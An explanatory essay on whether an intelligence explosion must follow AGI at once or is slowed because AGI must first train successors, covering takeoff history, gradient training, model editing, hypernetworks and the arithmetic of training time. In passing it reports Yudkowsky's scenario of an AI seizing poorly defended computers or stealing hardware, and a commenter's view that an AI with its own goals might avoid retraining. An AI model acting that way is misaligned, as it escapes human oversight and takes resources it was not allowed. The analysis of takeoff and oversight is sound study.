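# Whether an intelligence explosion must follow AGI at once, or AGI must first train its successors

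## The argument that AGI must first train its successors

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI so fast that progress that once took years takes months or less. Most accounts of it start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI about as able as skilled humans at most intellectual work, including AI research. Such an AI could try to improve AI. If it succeeded, the improved AI would be even better at AI research, and the process would repeat. Some writers concluded that AI might go from human level to far beyond it in only days.

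The retraining argument is a reply to the claim that an intelligence explosion must follow AGI at once. A modern AI's abilities are stored in an enormous collection of numbers that nobody knows how to write by hand. To get better numbers, an AGI would have to train a more capable successor on a large computing cluster. That takes weeks or months, during which people can watch the training and switch it off.

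It matters a lot whether the reply works. If the explosion takes a weekend, nobody will have time to add precautions, so they must all be in place beforehand, whereas over a year companies and governments can at least see it coming and argue about it.

### How a modern AI gets its abilities

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a language model, the numbers going in stand for a piece of text, and the numbers coming out give the odds of each possible next word. The weights are the numbers that the network multiplies by along the way, and large networks have billions or trillions of them. The code around the weights is short by comparison. The network's ability is in the values of the weights, and the same code with random weights produces gibberish.

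Training sets those values. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error, L. It then works out for every weight w the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would rise if that one weight went up a little. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. A training run repeats this correction many times on new data or tasks. Developers usually start with pretraining, a long stage on huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then refines the same model, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

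Inference means running a trained model to do work. A model can take notes, use tools and spend hours on a problem during inference, but its weights normally stay fixed. Developers can also change a model's scaffolding without changing its weights. Scaffolding is the prompts, tools and programs around a model that let it act as an agent.

A cluster is a set of AI chips, nowadays many thousands, connected so that they can all work on one training run. In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Matching an old model takes less time and fewer chips than the original run did. The researcher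 Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2 in three hours on a single eight-chip computer. But the retraining argument concerns runs that produce a model better than any so far.

### From Good to "Hard Takeoff"

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry that machines will surpass humans to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. The classic version came from the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion"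 would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

This argument starts with a machine above human level, so it needs an account of how a human-level machine would lead to one. Good gave a rough account in reply to B. V. Bowden, a computing pioneer. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the cost, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice as much.

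Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but he did not say how fast the intelligence explosion would then proceed. He expected the first such machine to be a vast artificial neural network, not a program that edited itself. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. Its successors would be new machines, though he allowed that a machine might gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The retraining argument is therefore consistent with most of Good's reasoning. An AGI that trains its successor on a cluster is still following the cycle he described, and the disagreement is over how long each generation takes.

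The very fast version comes more from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the 2000s he developed the idea of a "seed AI". *Lossy self-improvement* quotes a 2007 passage in which he defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding and self-modification. A seed AI would read its own source code, find the flaws and write something better. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is asked to invent a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI itself runs on the old method, it can install the new one in its own mind and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

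In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected an AI that rewrites itself either to stop improving quickly or to improve explosively. The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to late 2008 ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion). Yudkowsky compared human researchers, whose discoveries do not rewire their brains, to an investor who earns a fixed return and spends it, so that total earnings grow in a straight line (y = mt). He compared a self-rewriting AI to an investor who reinvests everything, so that growth is proportional to what has already accumulated (dy/dt = my) and earnings compound exponentially (y = e^(mt)). He thought a gradual climb would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect one.

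The equation holds for any value of m, and readers of the post noticed that the argument about self-rewriting doesn't determine that value. The doubling time of y is about 0.69/m, which could be an hour or a decade. One commenter asked why anyone who declines to make quantitative predictions should get to rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that humans can react only within a narrow range of the possible timescales, so an AI would probably be much too slow or much too fast to fall within it. That seems to me to be reasoning about an unknown number without evidence. It can guide a guess until somebody finds evidence about the number, which the retraining argument is meant to supply.

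According to Yudkowsky, an AI whose self-improvement had stalled could take over poorly defended computers across the internet or rent more cloud computing, and so run the same mind on thousands of times more hardware. In the explosion scenario of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI can still either rewrite its own software or buy or steal access to far more hardware, and it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

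The same report describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warned against reading the reactor as an argument by analogy, and uranium is not much like research. But the example shows that the speed of growth depends on both how much each round adds and how long a round takes. For AI, the length of a round is the generation time, the time it takes for an AI to produce an improved AI and for that AI to take over the work.

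The debate's standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A takeoff is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human intelligence in virtually every domain. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries), which leaves a takeoff lasting weeks unclassified. The labels can mislead, because a takeoff of eight months counts as moderate but would end before most legislatures had passed a bill.

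In Bostrom's formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). A compulsory training run fits this formula awkwardly because, besides making improvement harder, it imposes a wait that does not shrink in proportion to the number of researchers added.

### The reply from deep learning

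A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" who posted as luzr anticipated part of this argument in 2008. The commenter suspected that a real AI's code would be small and already well optimized, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients. Such an AI might have little power to reorganize its own thinking. But luzr granted that it could still build a better AI, so a hard takeoff remained possible even if the AI could not improve itself. Another commenter thought that if an AI can write a better AI, it hardly matters whether the result counts as the same AI. Both routes do lead to better AI, but the objection is less convincing about timing, because training a successor on a cluster for two months takes much longer than editing a file.

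Neural networks then became the dominant approach, and luzr's guess about learned coefficients came true. In 2023 a fuller statement of the reply appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place. Its author, who disclaimed any technical understanding of machine learning, asked whether self-improvement of the seed AI kind applies to deep learning, and answered "largely no". The author argued that a search-like process selects today's models, rather than developers designing them piece by piece, and that the resulting models are neither modular nor neatly organized. Even with good tools for inspecting its own workings, an AI would struggle to improve itself the way a programmer improves well-written software. An AGI might manage it eventually, but only long after AI had become dangerous or had transformed the world by other means.

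The author did expect feedback loops, with AI helping to train more capable successors. Each round would require a great deal of money and computing power, which would limit its speed. People who had expected a takeoff within hours or weeks because of self-rewriting code should therefore be less confident. The author granted that a chain of successors could still produce an intelligence explosion, and that there were other routes to a sudden jump, such as a stock of idle hardware.

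The post also made a separate argument that each further gain in intelligence requires disproportionately more computation, and that even a working seed AI would disappoint. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues similarly that the effort each improvement requires may grow faster than the AI's ability to supply it, in which case self-improvement would level off instead of running away. If that is true, an explosion may never come, however short the training runs are. The retraining argument is more modest, claiming only that each generation takes time, even if each is a large improvement on the last.

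Stated in full, it runs as follows.

1. A modern AI's ability lies in its weights, and nobody can write better weights by hand.
2. Better weights come only from large-scale training.
3. Large-scale training takes a large cluster and weeks or months.
4. People can watch such a training run and stop it.

Therefore AGI does not imply an immediate intelligence explosion.

The first premise is plainly true of human programmers. People disagree about whether it would stay true of an AI much better than they are at understanding neural networks. Even if it would, a popular reply is that weights are like compiled code, the machine-readable file that a computer generates from what a programmer wrote. Programmers improve a program by changing the source and compiling again, not by editing the compiled file. The source of a neural network is its architecture, data and training code, all of which an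 AGI could rewrite in an afternoon. This is a good point, but most of those changes would require training the network again, so the reply partly supports the argument that AGI must first train its successors.

The second premise therefore depends heavily on the word "only". Changes to some of the source, such as the scaffolding, take effect without training, and a little extra training can change a model too. For the premise to hold, such gains must be too small to drive an explosion by themselves.

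Some critics of self-improvement would add further requirements to the third premise. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that an AI cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. If so, the training run is only part of the generation time. An older reference entry, *AI Takeoff*, also lists a learning algorithm too demanding for the available hardware among the possible causes of a soft takeoff, one that lasts years or decades.

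Defenders of the older case reply that it never depended on seed AI. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, written in defence of MIRI, accepts that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, but doubts that he was ever very confident in it. These defenders still conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will improve rapidly by some route. That may be true, but self-rewriting code was what made a timescale of days seem natural, and anyone who gives it up needs another reason to expect one so short.

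### Three readings of the conclusion

Taken literally, "AGI does not imply an immediate explosion" means only that an explosion need not come at once, and one plausible path with a delay is enough to establish that. People usually want the stronger conclusion that the explosion will not come at once, which requires ruling out every faster path. They also mean different things by "at once", and often add a claim about control without saying so.

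In its mildest version, the argument is that no explosion will come within days of AGI. This requires only the first two premises and the half of the third that concerns time. If every substantial improvement requires a training run of several weeks, no explosion will happen in the first several days, regardless of who owns the cluster or whether anyone is watching.

It takes much more to show that no explosion will come within about a year, because several generations could fit into that time. The outcome depends on how many fit and how much each one adds. Suppose, for illustration, that ability were a single number and that each successor multiplied it by g after a generation time of T months. The total gain after a year would be g^(12/T). If each generation doubled ability, monthly generations would give a gain of 2^12, or 4,096, while six-month generations would give only 4. But six-month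 generations that each multiplied ability by 64 would also reach 4,096, and monthly ones that each increased it by a tenth would give about 3. The four premises contain no information about g, so someone who accepts all of them can still expect an explosion within a year.

The claim that an explosion would happen under effective supervision depends on different parts of the argument. It depends on the fourth premise and on the other half of the third, the large cluster, because a run on 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than a run on eight. It also depends on the first two premises, because watching the big training runs would help little if the AI were improving by some other route. The people watching must also be able to tell that a run is going wrong and be willing to stop it, which the premises don't cover. This can't be taken for granted, since OpenAI told reporters that other AI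 models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios.

The speed of an intelligence explosion does not by itself determine how closely people supervise it. They might keep firm control of one that took eight months, or let one run for five years without ever trying to stop it.

### When the clock starts

All of these readings count time from the arrival of AGI, and in late 2026 people still disagreed about whether it had arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* collected the reactions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. The ARC Prize Foundation,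 which runs a reasoning test on which Astra had scored highly, called the model meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing, though he said AGI was "sort of" here.

Part of the trouble is that definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that the charter's definition depends on a judgement about which work is valuable, and that the other doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks and with what tools.

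If Brockman is right, three months had passed since the first AGI by early December 2026 without an explosion, so the mildest reading has already come true in that case. That reading remains untested if Walsh is right. Whether a model is called AGI matters less here than whether it can design a better model, which Good's loop requires. A model could outperform most office workers without being able to do that. According to Hindustan Times, no AI model could yet build its own successor in June 2026, although large models could already build smaller ones unaided. For the retraining argument, the delay should be counted from when an AI can do the whole job of building its successor.

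## Can an AI write better weights directly?

The first two premises of the retraining argument are that nobody can write better weights by hand and that better weights come only from large-scale training. Whether they would also hold for a much more capable AI depends on what training provides that the AI would have to get some other way if it wrote the weights directly.

### What a gradient update works out

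Take a network with only two weights. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, and a training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 10. The network computes h = 2 and y = 6, so the error, defined as L = (y − 10)², is 16.

The training program now works backwards from the error, a method called backpropagation. The slope of the error with respect to the output y is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, so raising y a little would lower the error. Since y = w₂h, the slope for w₂ is −8 × 2 = −16. Since h = w₁x, the slope for w₁ is −8 × 3 × 2 = −48. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ rises from 3 to 3.16 and w₁ from 1 to 1.48. The output becomes 9.35, and the error falls from 16 to about 0.42.

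The calculation needed data, because it uses the input and the correct answer. It needed a score, because the −8 measures how wrong the output was and in which direction. It also needed a pass through the network, because nobody knows that h is 2 until the network has run. The slope for w₁ contains w₂, so the right change to one weight depends on the values of others. After the step, the slopes have changed to about −8 for w₁ and −4 for w₂, so the program has to compute them again before it takes another step.

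Backpropagation finds the slope of the error for every weight in one backward sweep, which takes only about twice as much compute as running the network forward, however many weights there are. Finding those slopes by nudging each weight separately would take a trillion runs for a network with a trillion weights. Random guessing is no better. For very small changes, a random step typically changes the error by about 1/√N as much as a gradient step of the same length, where N is the number of weights. That is about a millionth as much for a trillion weights, and half the time the random step increases the error.

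The hard part of writing weights directly is knowing which numbers to write, not writing them down. If an AI wrote out a trillion weights at 100 tokens a second, with one weight per token (the unit of text that a language model produces, about the length of a short word), one copy would take 10¹²/100 = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years. A million copies sharing the work would take 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours. The AI could also write a short program to fill in the numbers, as training code already does. Splitting up the work doesn't remove the problem of choosing the numbers, because each copy would need to know what the others were writing.

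### Editing facts

People have been deliberately changing weights for years, on a modest scale. Model editing changes a fact stored in a network, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays, without retraining the network. Two well-known methods are ROME, which changes one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT, which changes thousands at once.

Both treat certain layers of the network as lookup tables. A list of numbers that stands for a subject (the key, k) goes in, and a list that stands for what the network associates with the subject (the value, m) comes out. The layer's weights W do the lookup, so Wk is close to m. An editor looks for a small change Δ that gives the new values for the new keys and keeps the old values for the old ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to come out exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared errors,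 which allows it to insert a batch of facts in one go. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) derive the change as

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys, and R is the difference between the target values and the values the old weights give. C₀ summarises the keys already in use and keeps the change to the weights small in the directions that old facts depend on.

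One formula replaces thousands of small corrections to the weights, but using it still requires some of the work of training. The formula needs R, and to get R the editor must first find a value that would make the network output the new fact. MEMIT finds this value by gradient descent, the same repeated correction that training uses. Here gradient descent adjusts a short list of numbers instead of the weights, but it still needs a target answer and repeated passes through the network.

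Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. Accuracy on those facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and was 89.7% on reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead left the model with 21.0% accuracy on the edited facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

MEMIT also breaks down when edits come one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-J. MEMIT's edits increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts, though the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits under ROME. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MEMIT on 20,000 edits in batches of 100. An 8-billion-weight Llama model then got 0.14% of the edited facts right on one standard set of questions, compared with 90.6%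 when they used their own editor, StableEdit.

StableEdit rescales each new gradient using running statistics on the gradients from all the edits so far. This keeps each change small and in a direction that hardly interferes with earlier ones. The researchers ran sequences of up to 2 million edits, which would take a little over two days at about a tenth of a second per edit. An AI could keep its facts up to date this way.

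It's less clear that an edit replaces the old answer in the model. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that edited models that had produced the new answer in an ordinary test often went back to the old one when offered both. Even the ordinary scores depend on how much help the test gives. One editor, UltraEdit, scored 89.9% when the test supplied the correct preceding text at each step, and 58.5% when the model had to write the whole answer. Questions that require combining several facts are harder still. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a model edited 20,000 times with StableEdit got 37% of them right.

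A more basic limitation for an intelligence explosion is that giving an AI that does research more up-to-date facts makes it more useful, but not much better at research. Ma and colleagues count it as a success that StableEdit left a model's general language scores roughly unchanged after 30,000 edits.

### Designing circuits on purpose

To write a new ability into a network, an AI would have to know what computation the ability consists of and how to express it in weights. People can already do this for small programs. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, takes a program written in a special-purpose language and outputs the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that runs it. It uses no training data or gradients. Its example programs include ones that count how often each symbol occurs, sort a list, or check that brackets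 match.

A compiler can produce working weights without training, but somebody has to supply the program. Nobody has a program for having good research ideas, which is why people train networks. Compiled networks are also wasteful, because the compiler gives each variable its own space, whereas trained networks pack many features into the same space.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its weights. Researchers have done this thoroughly for tiny networks, such as one that adds numbers and takes the remainder, and partially for narrow behaviours in language models. MEMIT itself uses some interpretability. Before editing GPT-J, Meng and colleagues disrupted parts of the network to see which ones mattered for recalling facts, and chose six layers near the beginning. This let them change the model's answers about Michael Jordan, but explaining why one model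 is better than another at planning an experiment would take far more understanding.

An AI that could fully explain how a large model works might find clumsy circuits and replace them with better ones. No known principle rules this out, and AIs are likely to get better at interpretability along with everything else. But the easiest circuits to design are those that do something we can already write as a program, and a model can usually run that program as an outside tool. Writing long multiplication into the weights gains little if the model has a calculator. The valuable circuits would be for abilities that nobody can currently write down, and to design those the AI would need to understand intelligence itself, which requires much more than being able to read weights.

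### Letting a model choose its own lessons

A less ambitious approach keeps gradient descent but has the model write its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called SEAL. The model is given a passage and lists its implications. A training program then fine-tunes the model on that list, which means training the existing model a little further. The researchers test the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing the lists that lead to the best scores.

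With no update to its weights, a 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the raw passage hardly helped (33.5%), but training on the model's own notes raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model had learned to write notes that taught it more, and the score rose to 47.0%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

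In a second experiment, a 1-billion-weight model chose the settings and data transformations for its own training on visual puzzles. Its success rate was 72.5%, up from 20% before it had learned how to choose. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked to be solvable with well-chosen training.

SEAL also forgets earlier passages, and its scores on them gradually fell as the researchers fed it new ones. Learning to write good notes is slow, because each trial requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds even at this size. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rebuilds the scaffolding around the model. But both projects let the model choose only the training data and a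 few settings, and applied them through a fixed procedure.

SEAL therefore still needs gradients. It challenges the second premise only on the words "large-scale", because each of its updates is tiny. Whether many small updates can add up to a much better model is a question about post-training in general.

### Networks that write weights

A more radical approach is to train one network, called a hypernetwork, to write weights for another. The main difficulty is generalization rather than size alone. *Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier generator called RPG can write 200 million weights in minutes. But in the paper's comparison, RPG did well only at reproducing kinds of weights it had seen in training, and it could hardly write useful weights for a new dataset.

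The systems that do handle new tasks write adapters, which are small corrections to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, replaces a matrix of weights W with

W + αBA

where α is a scaling factor and B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, B and A have 65,536 numbers between them, so there are 256 times fewer numbers to get right.

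In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues trained a hypernetwork that takes a plain-language description of a task and outputs an adapter in a single pass. The adapter modifies Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, using 3.4 million new numbers, or about one for every 2,000 weights. They trained the hypernetwork on 479 tasks and tested it on ten benchmarks outside that set.

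| What the model had to help it | Average score on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8 |
| The task description in its prompt | 60.6 |
| The average of adapters trained on single tasks | 60.9 |
| One adapter trained on all the tasks together | 66.3 |
| An adapter written by Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 |

One ordinary adapter, without a hypernetwork, also provides most of the gain over the bare model. Adapters trained on the benchmarks' own data did better still on demanding skills. On grade-school maths problems they scored 53.5, against 45.8 for Text-to-LoRA and 40.9 for the bare model. A one-sentence description of the task evidently contains less information than a set of maths problems with answers.

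Drag-and-Drop LLMs writes an adapter in seconds from a batch of example questions, without answers, instead of from a description. Liang and colleagues report average gains of up to 30% over the strongest of the adapters they trained it on, but those adapters were for other datasets, and some of them had made the model worse. On the same kind of maths problems, the training adapters averaged 42.9, the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model scored 64.4, and Drag-and-Drop scored 66.3, a gain of about two points over the untouched model. The gain was larger on a set of science questions, where a half-billion-weight model went from 38.3 to 51.6. When the researchers trained Drag-and-Drop on only two datasets, it hardly improved on the adapters it had learned from.

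The fastest of these systems, *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), turns a document into an adapter in under a second. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-weight model with the adapter alone kept 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt.

The most striking and most recent result comes from *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in late November. It tested a 4-billion-weight agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. When the agent fails, a supervisor, which can be the same model, writes down what went wrong. A hypernetwork turns this feedback into an adapter, and the agent tries again, for up to ten attempts in total. This loop does not use backpropagation. The agent eventually succeeded at 92.7% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% when similar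 feedback went into the prompt instead of the weights. A common reinforcement learning method reached 84.0% while using over 25 times as many practice attempts in training, and the researchers found that vSFT stayed ahead when both had the same number of retries. On a simulated shopping site, vSFT reached 49.0% and the best reinforcement learning method reached 50.0%.

This is learning from experience through rapid changes to the weights, which a fast version of self-improvement would need. But the hypernetwork first needed ordinary gradient training on records of successful attempts. Without this step, an off-the-shelf version had a success rate near zero. By the tenth try the agent is better at putting a clean tomato in a microwave, but the hypernetwork is no better at writing weights, because the loop doesn't change it. An explosion needs the hypernetwork to improve too.

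An entire frontier model would be hard for a hypernetwork to write in one go. *SHINE* (2026), which describes another hypernetwork, notes that writing even a full set of adapters places a heavy burden on the design. In the largest version of Text-to-LoRA, the final layer needs 512 connections for each number it outputs. A hypernetwork built that way to write a trillion weights at once would need 512 trillion connections in its last layer. Engineers could avoid this by having it write the weights in pieces. The smallest Text-to-LoRA does so with just 5 million weights of its own, and its average score drops only from 67.7 to 65.9.

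Choosing what to train such a hypernetwork on is harder. It could learn to copy finished weights, but none exist for a model better than today's best. Copying also generalises badly. When Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA to reproduce existing adapters, it matched the average score of the nine adapters in its training set but failed on unseen tasks. The version that generalised learned from the training tasks' questions and answers, by adjusting the hypernetwork until its adapters made the target model answer better. This requires running the target model and sending the error back through it at every training step. For a frontier-sized target, that would be a large training run, so the second premise would still hold for the first such hypernetwork, though perhaps not for every model it later wrote.

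### Merging

Developers can also compute new weights from old ones by model merging, which combines two or more trained networks, usually trained from the same parent model, into one. The simplest method averages each weight across the networks. Merging works on networks of any size and takes little more time than reading their files.

The averaged adapter in the table beats having no adapter by about five points, but training one adapter on all the tasks adds roughly another five. Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from many separate household tasks into one, and did the same for the shopping tasks. An agent with the merged adapter did substantially better on other tasks of the same kind than an agent without it did on its first try. So a thousand copies of an AI, each learning something different, could pool part of what they had learned without a joint training run.

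Merging tends to fail when the networks weren't trained from the same starting model. Two separately trained networks may do the same job with different neurons, and averaging their weights then produces a network that works poorly. Merging also requires networks that somebody has already trained. Nothing in the procedure should make the merged model much better at any one task than the best of the originals, though combining skills might sometimes have that effect.

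### Can anyone skip the gradient?

Commenters raised many of these questions in response to the 2023 LessWrong post that doubted self-improvement in deep learning. One of the main objections was the compiled-code reply, that an AI doesn't need to edit its own weights if it can improve the architecture, data and training code that produce them.

This seems right as an answer to the claim that neural networks can't improve themselves. The post's author responded that better source code might not help much, but that is a guess about the returns to research and has nothing to do with how networks store their abilities. The comparison with compiling is much weaker as an answer about timing. A compiler usually takes minutes, and its output does what the source specifies. Training a large model takes far longer, and nobody can tell from the training code what the new model will be able to do, so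 somebody has to test it. One commenter added that an AI with goals of its own might not want to retrain at all, because it would struggle to ensure that its successor shared those goals.

Another commenter defended direct editing, arguing that AIs learned to predict how proteins fold, so they might also learn to predict the effects of editing a network's weights, and then to build reasoning circuits directly. The author replied that the information in a gradient isn't available without running the gradient computation "or something equivalent to it", and that predicting good updates without feedback from real results seemed fanciful.

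The analogy with proteins is stronger than this answer implies, but it also raises the problem of getting enough examples. Protein-folding AI learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. An AI could produce its own examples of weight edits by making changes and running the results, and each training run also leaves a long record of weights, updates and effects. Producing examples takes little compute with small networks, but with the largest ones, each example means running an enormous model on enough tasks to detect a slight improvement. Lessons from small networks might carry over to large ones, but nobody knows how far.

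The author's claim about gradients is an expectation, but part of it can be made precise. In the two-weight network, anyone who knows that the slope for w₂ is −16 and that h is 2 can work out that the output was 6. Getting exact slopes therefore requires working out, by some method, what the network did with the data. But no theorem shows that the usual forward and backward passes need the least computation. An AI also doesn't need exact slopes, since ordinary training uses rough estimates from a small sample of data at each step.

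The words "something equivalent" are also ambiguous. If they cover any computation that produces a good update, the claim is true by definition and implies nothing about how long the computation takes. If they mean a computation that takes as much compute as backpropagation, Doc-to-LoRA is a small counterexample, because a single pass through its hypernetwork replaces a series of gradient steps. Doc-to-LoRA describes the trained hypernetwork as amortizing the backpropagation that the older method requires, which means that the gradients are computed in advance, during the hypernetwork's training, and every later document benefits from them.

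That distinction matters for the timing of an explosion. A company could in principle spend months training a general-purpose weight writer before AGI arrived, and an AGI with access to it could then make large changes to its own weights within days. The total computation might be no smaller than the author expects, but much of it would already be done. Existing systems are far from this, since they write only small corrections for models of at most about 8 billion weights. Liang and colleagues think that going from 7 billion to 70 billion will require new architectures and algorithms.

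These systems write an adapter without a backward pass, but they still need data and a score, either at that point or beforehand. Doc-to-LoRA is given the document, and vSFT is given the failed attempt and a signal that it failed. Drag-and-Drop can write an adapter without being given answers only because the adapters it trained on came from datasets that included them.

Another participant in the thread made the more modest objection that predicting the effects of edits might be possible, but would probably take more computation than giving the model good tools and fine-tuning it to use them. This objection has held up better. It has mostly been right about general ability, though hypernetworks already need less computation for narrow corrections to small models. The second premise would be in serious doubt if a hypernetwork made a frontier model better at research in general, and the improved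 model could then write a better hypernetwork without a large training run, but none of these systems has done either.

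## How long it takes to train a successor

The third premise of the retraining argument is that large-scale training takes a large cluster and weeks or months. The part about time is mostly arithmetic. The length of a run is

T = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed, and u is the share of that peak that the cluster achieves in practice. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose the cluster achieves 40% of its peak. It then does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

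These were realistic numbers for a frontier model in early 2025. Grok-3, which xAI released that February, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. xAI reportedly trained it on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Min 2026, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*). Each H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

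With the same chips and the same 40%, other combinations give very different times.

| Operations in the run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Newer chips shorten all of these times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which data centres have been installing since 2025, have a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak would finish the 10²⁶-operation run in under 12 days. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak and would cut the run to about six days if the cluster still achieved 40%. Some clusters achieve more than 40%. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

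The formula fits at least one real run fairly well. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which should take 67 days at 40% of their peak speed. The best-known figure for that run is 54 days, but *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes those 54 days as a snapshot of the pretraining, so the full run took longer.

The length of a frontier run is therefore largely a choice. A company with 100,000 Blackwell chips could stop after 12 days, or continue for three months and do nearly eight times as many operations. Companies have mostly used bigger clusters to train bigger models instead of finishing sooner. An AGI in a hurry could choose a smaller run, and one of 10²⁵ operations would take a little over a day on that cluster. The premise holds only if a successor worth having needs a run near the limit of what the cluster can do. Whether it does depends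 on how fast the computing needed for a given ability is falling.

### Why more chips don't always help

According to the formula, ten times as many chips finish a run in a tenth of the time. This holds only up to a point. A bigger cluster can finish each update faster, but it can't start an update until it has finished the one before, because the slopes change with every update.

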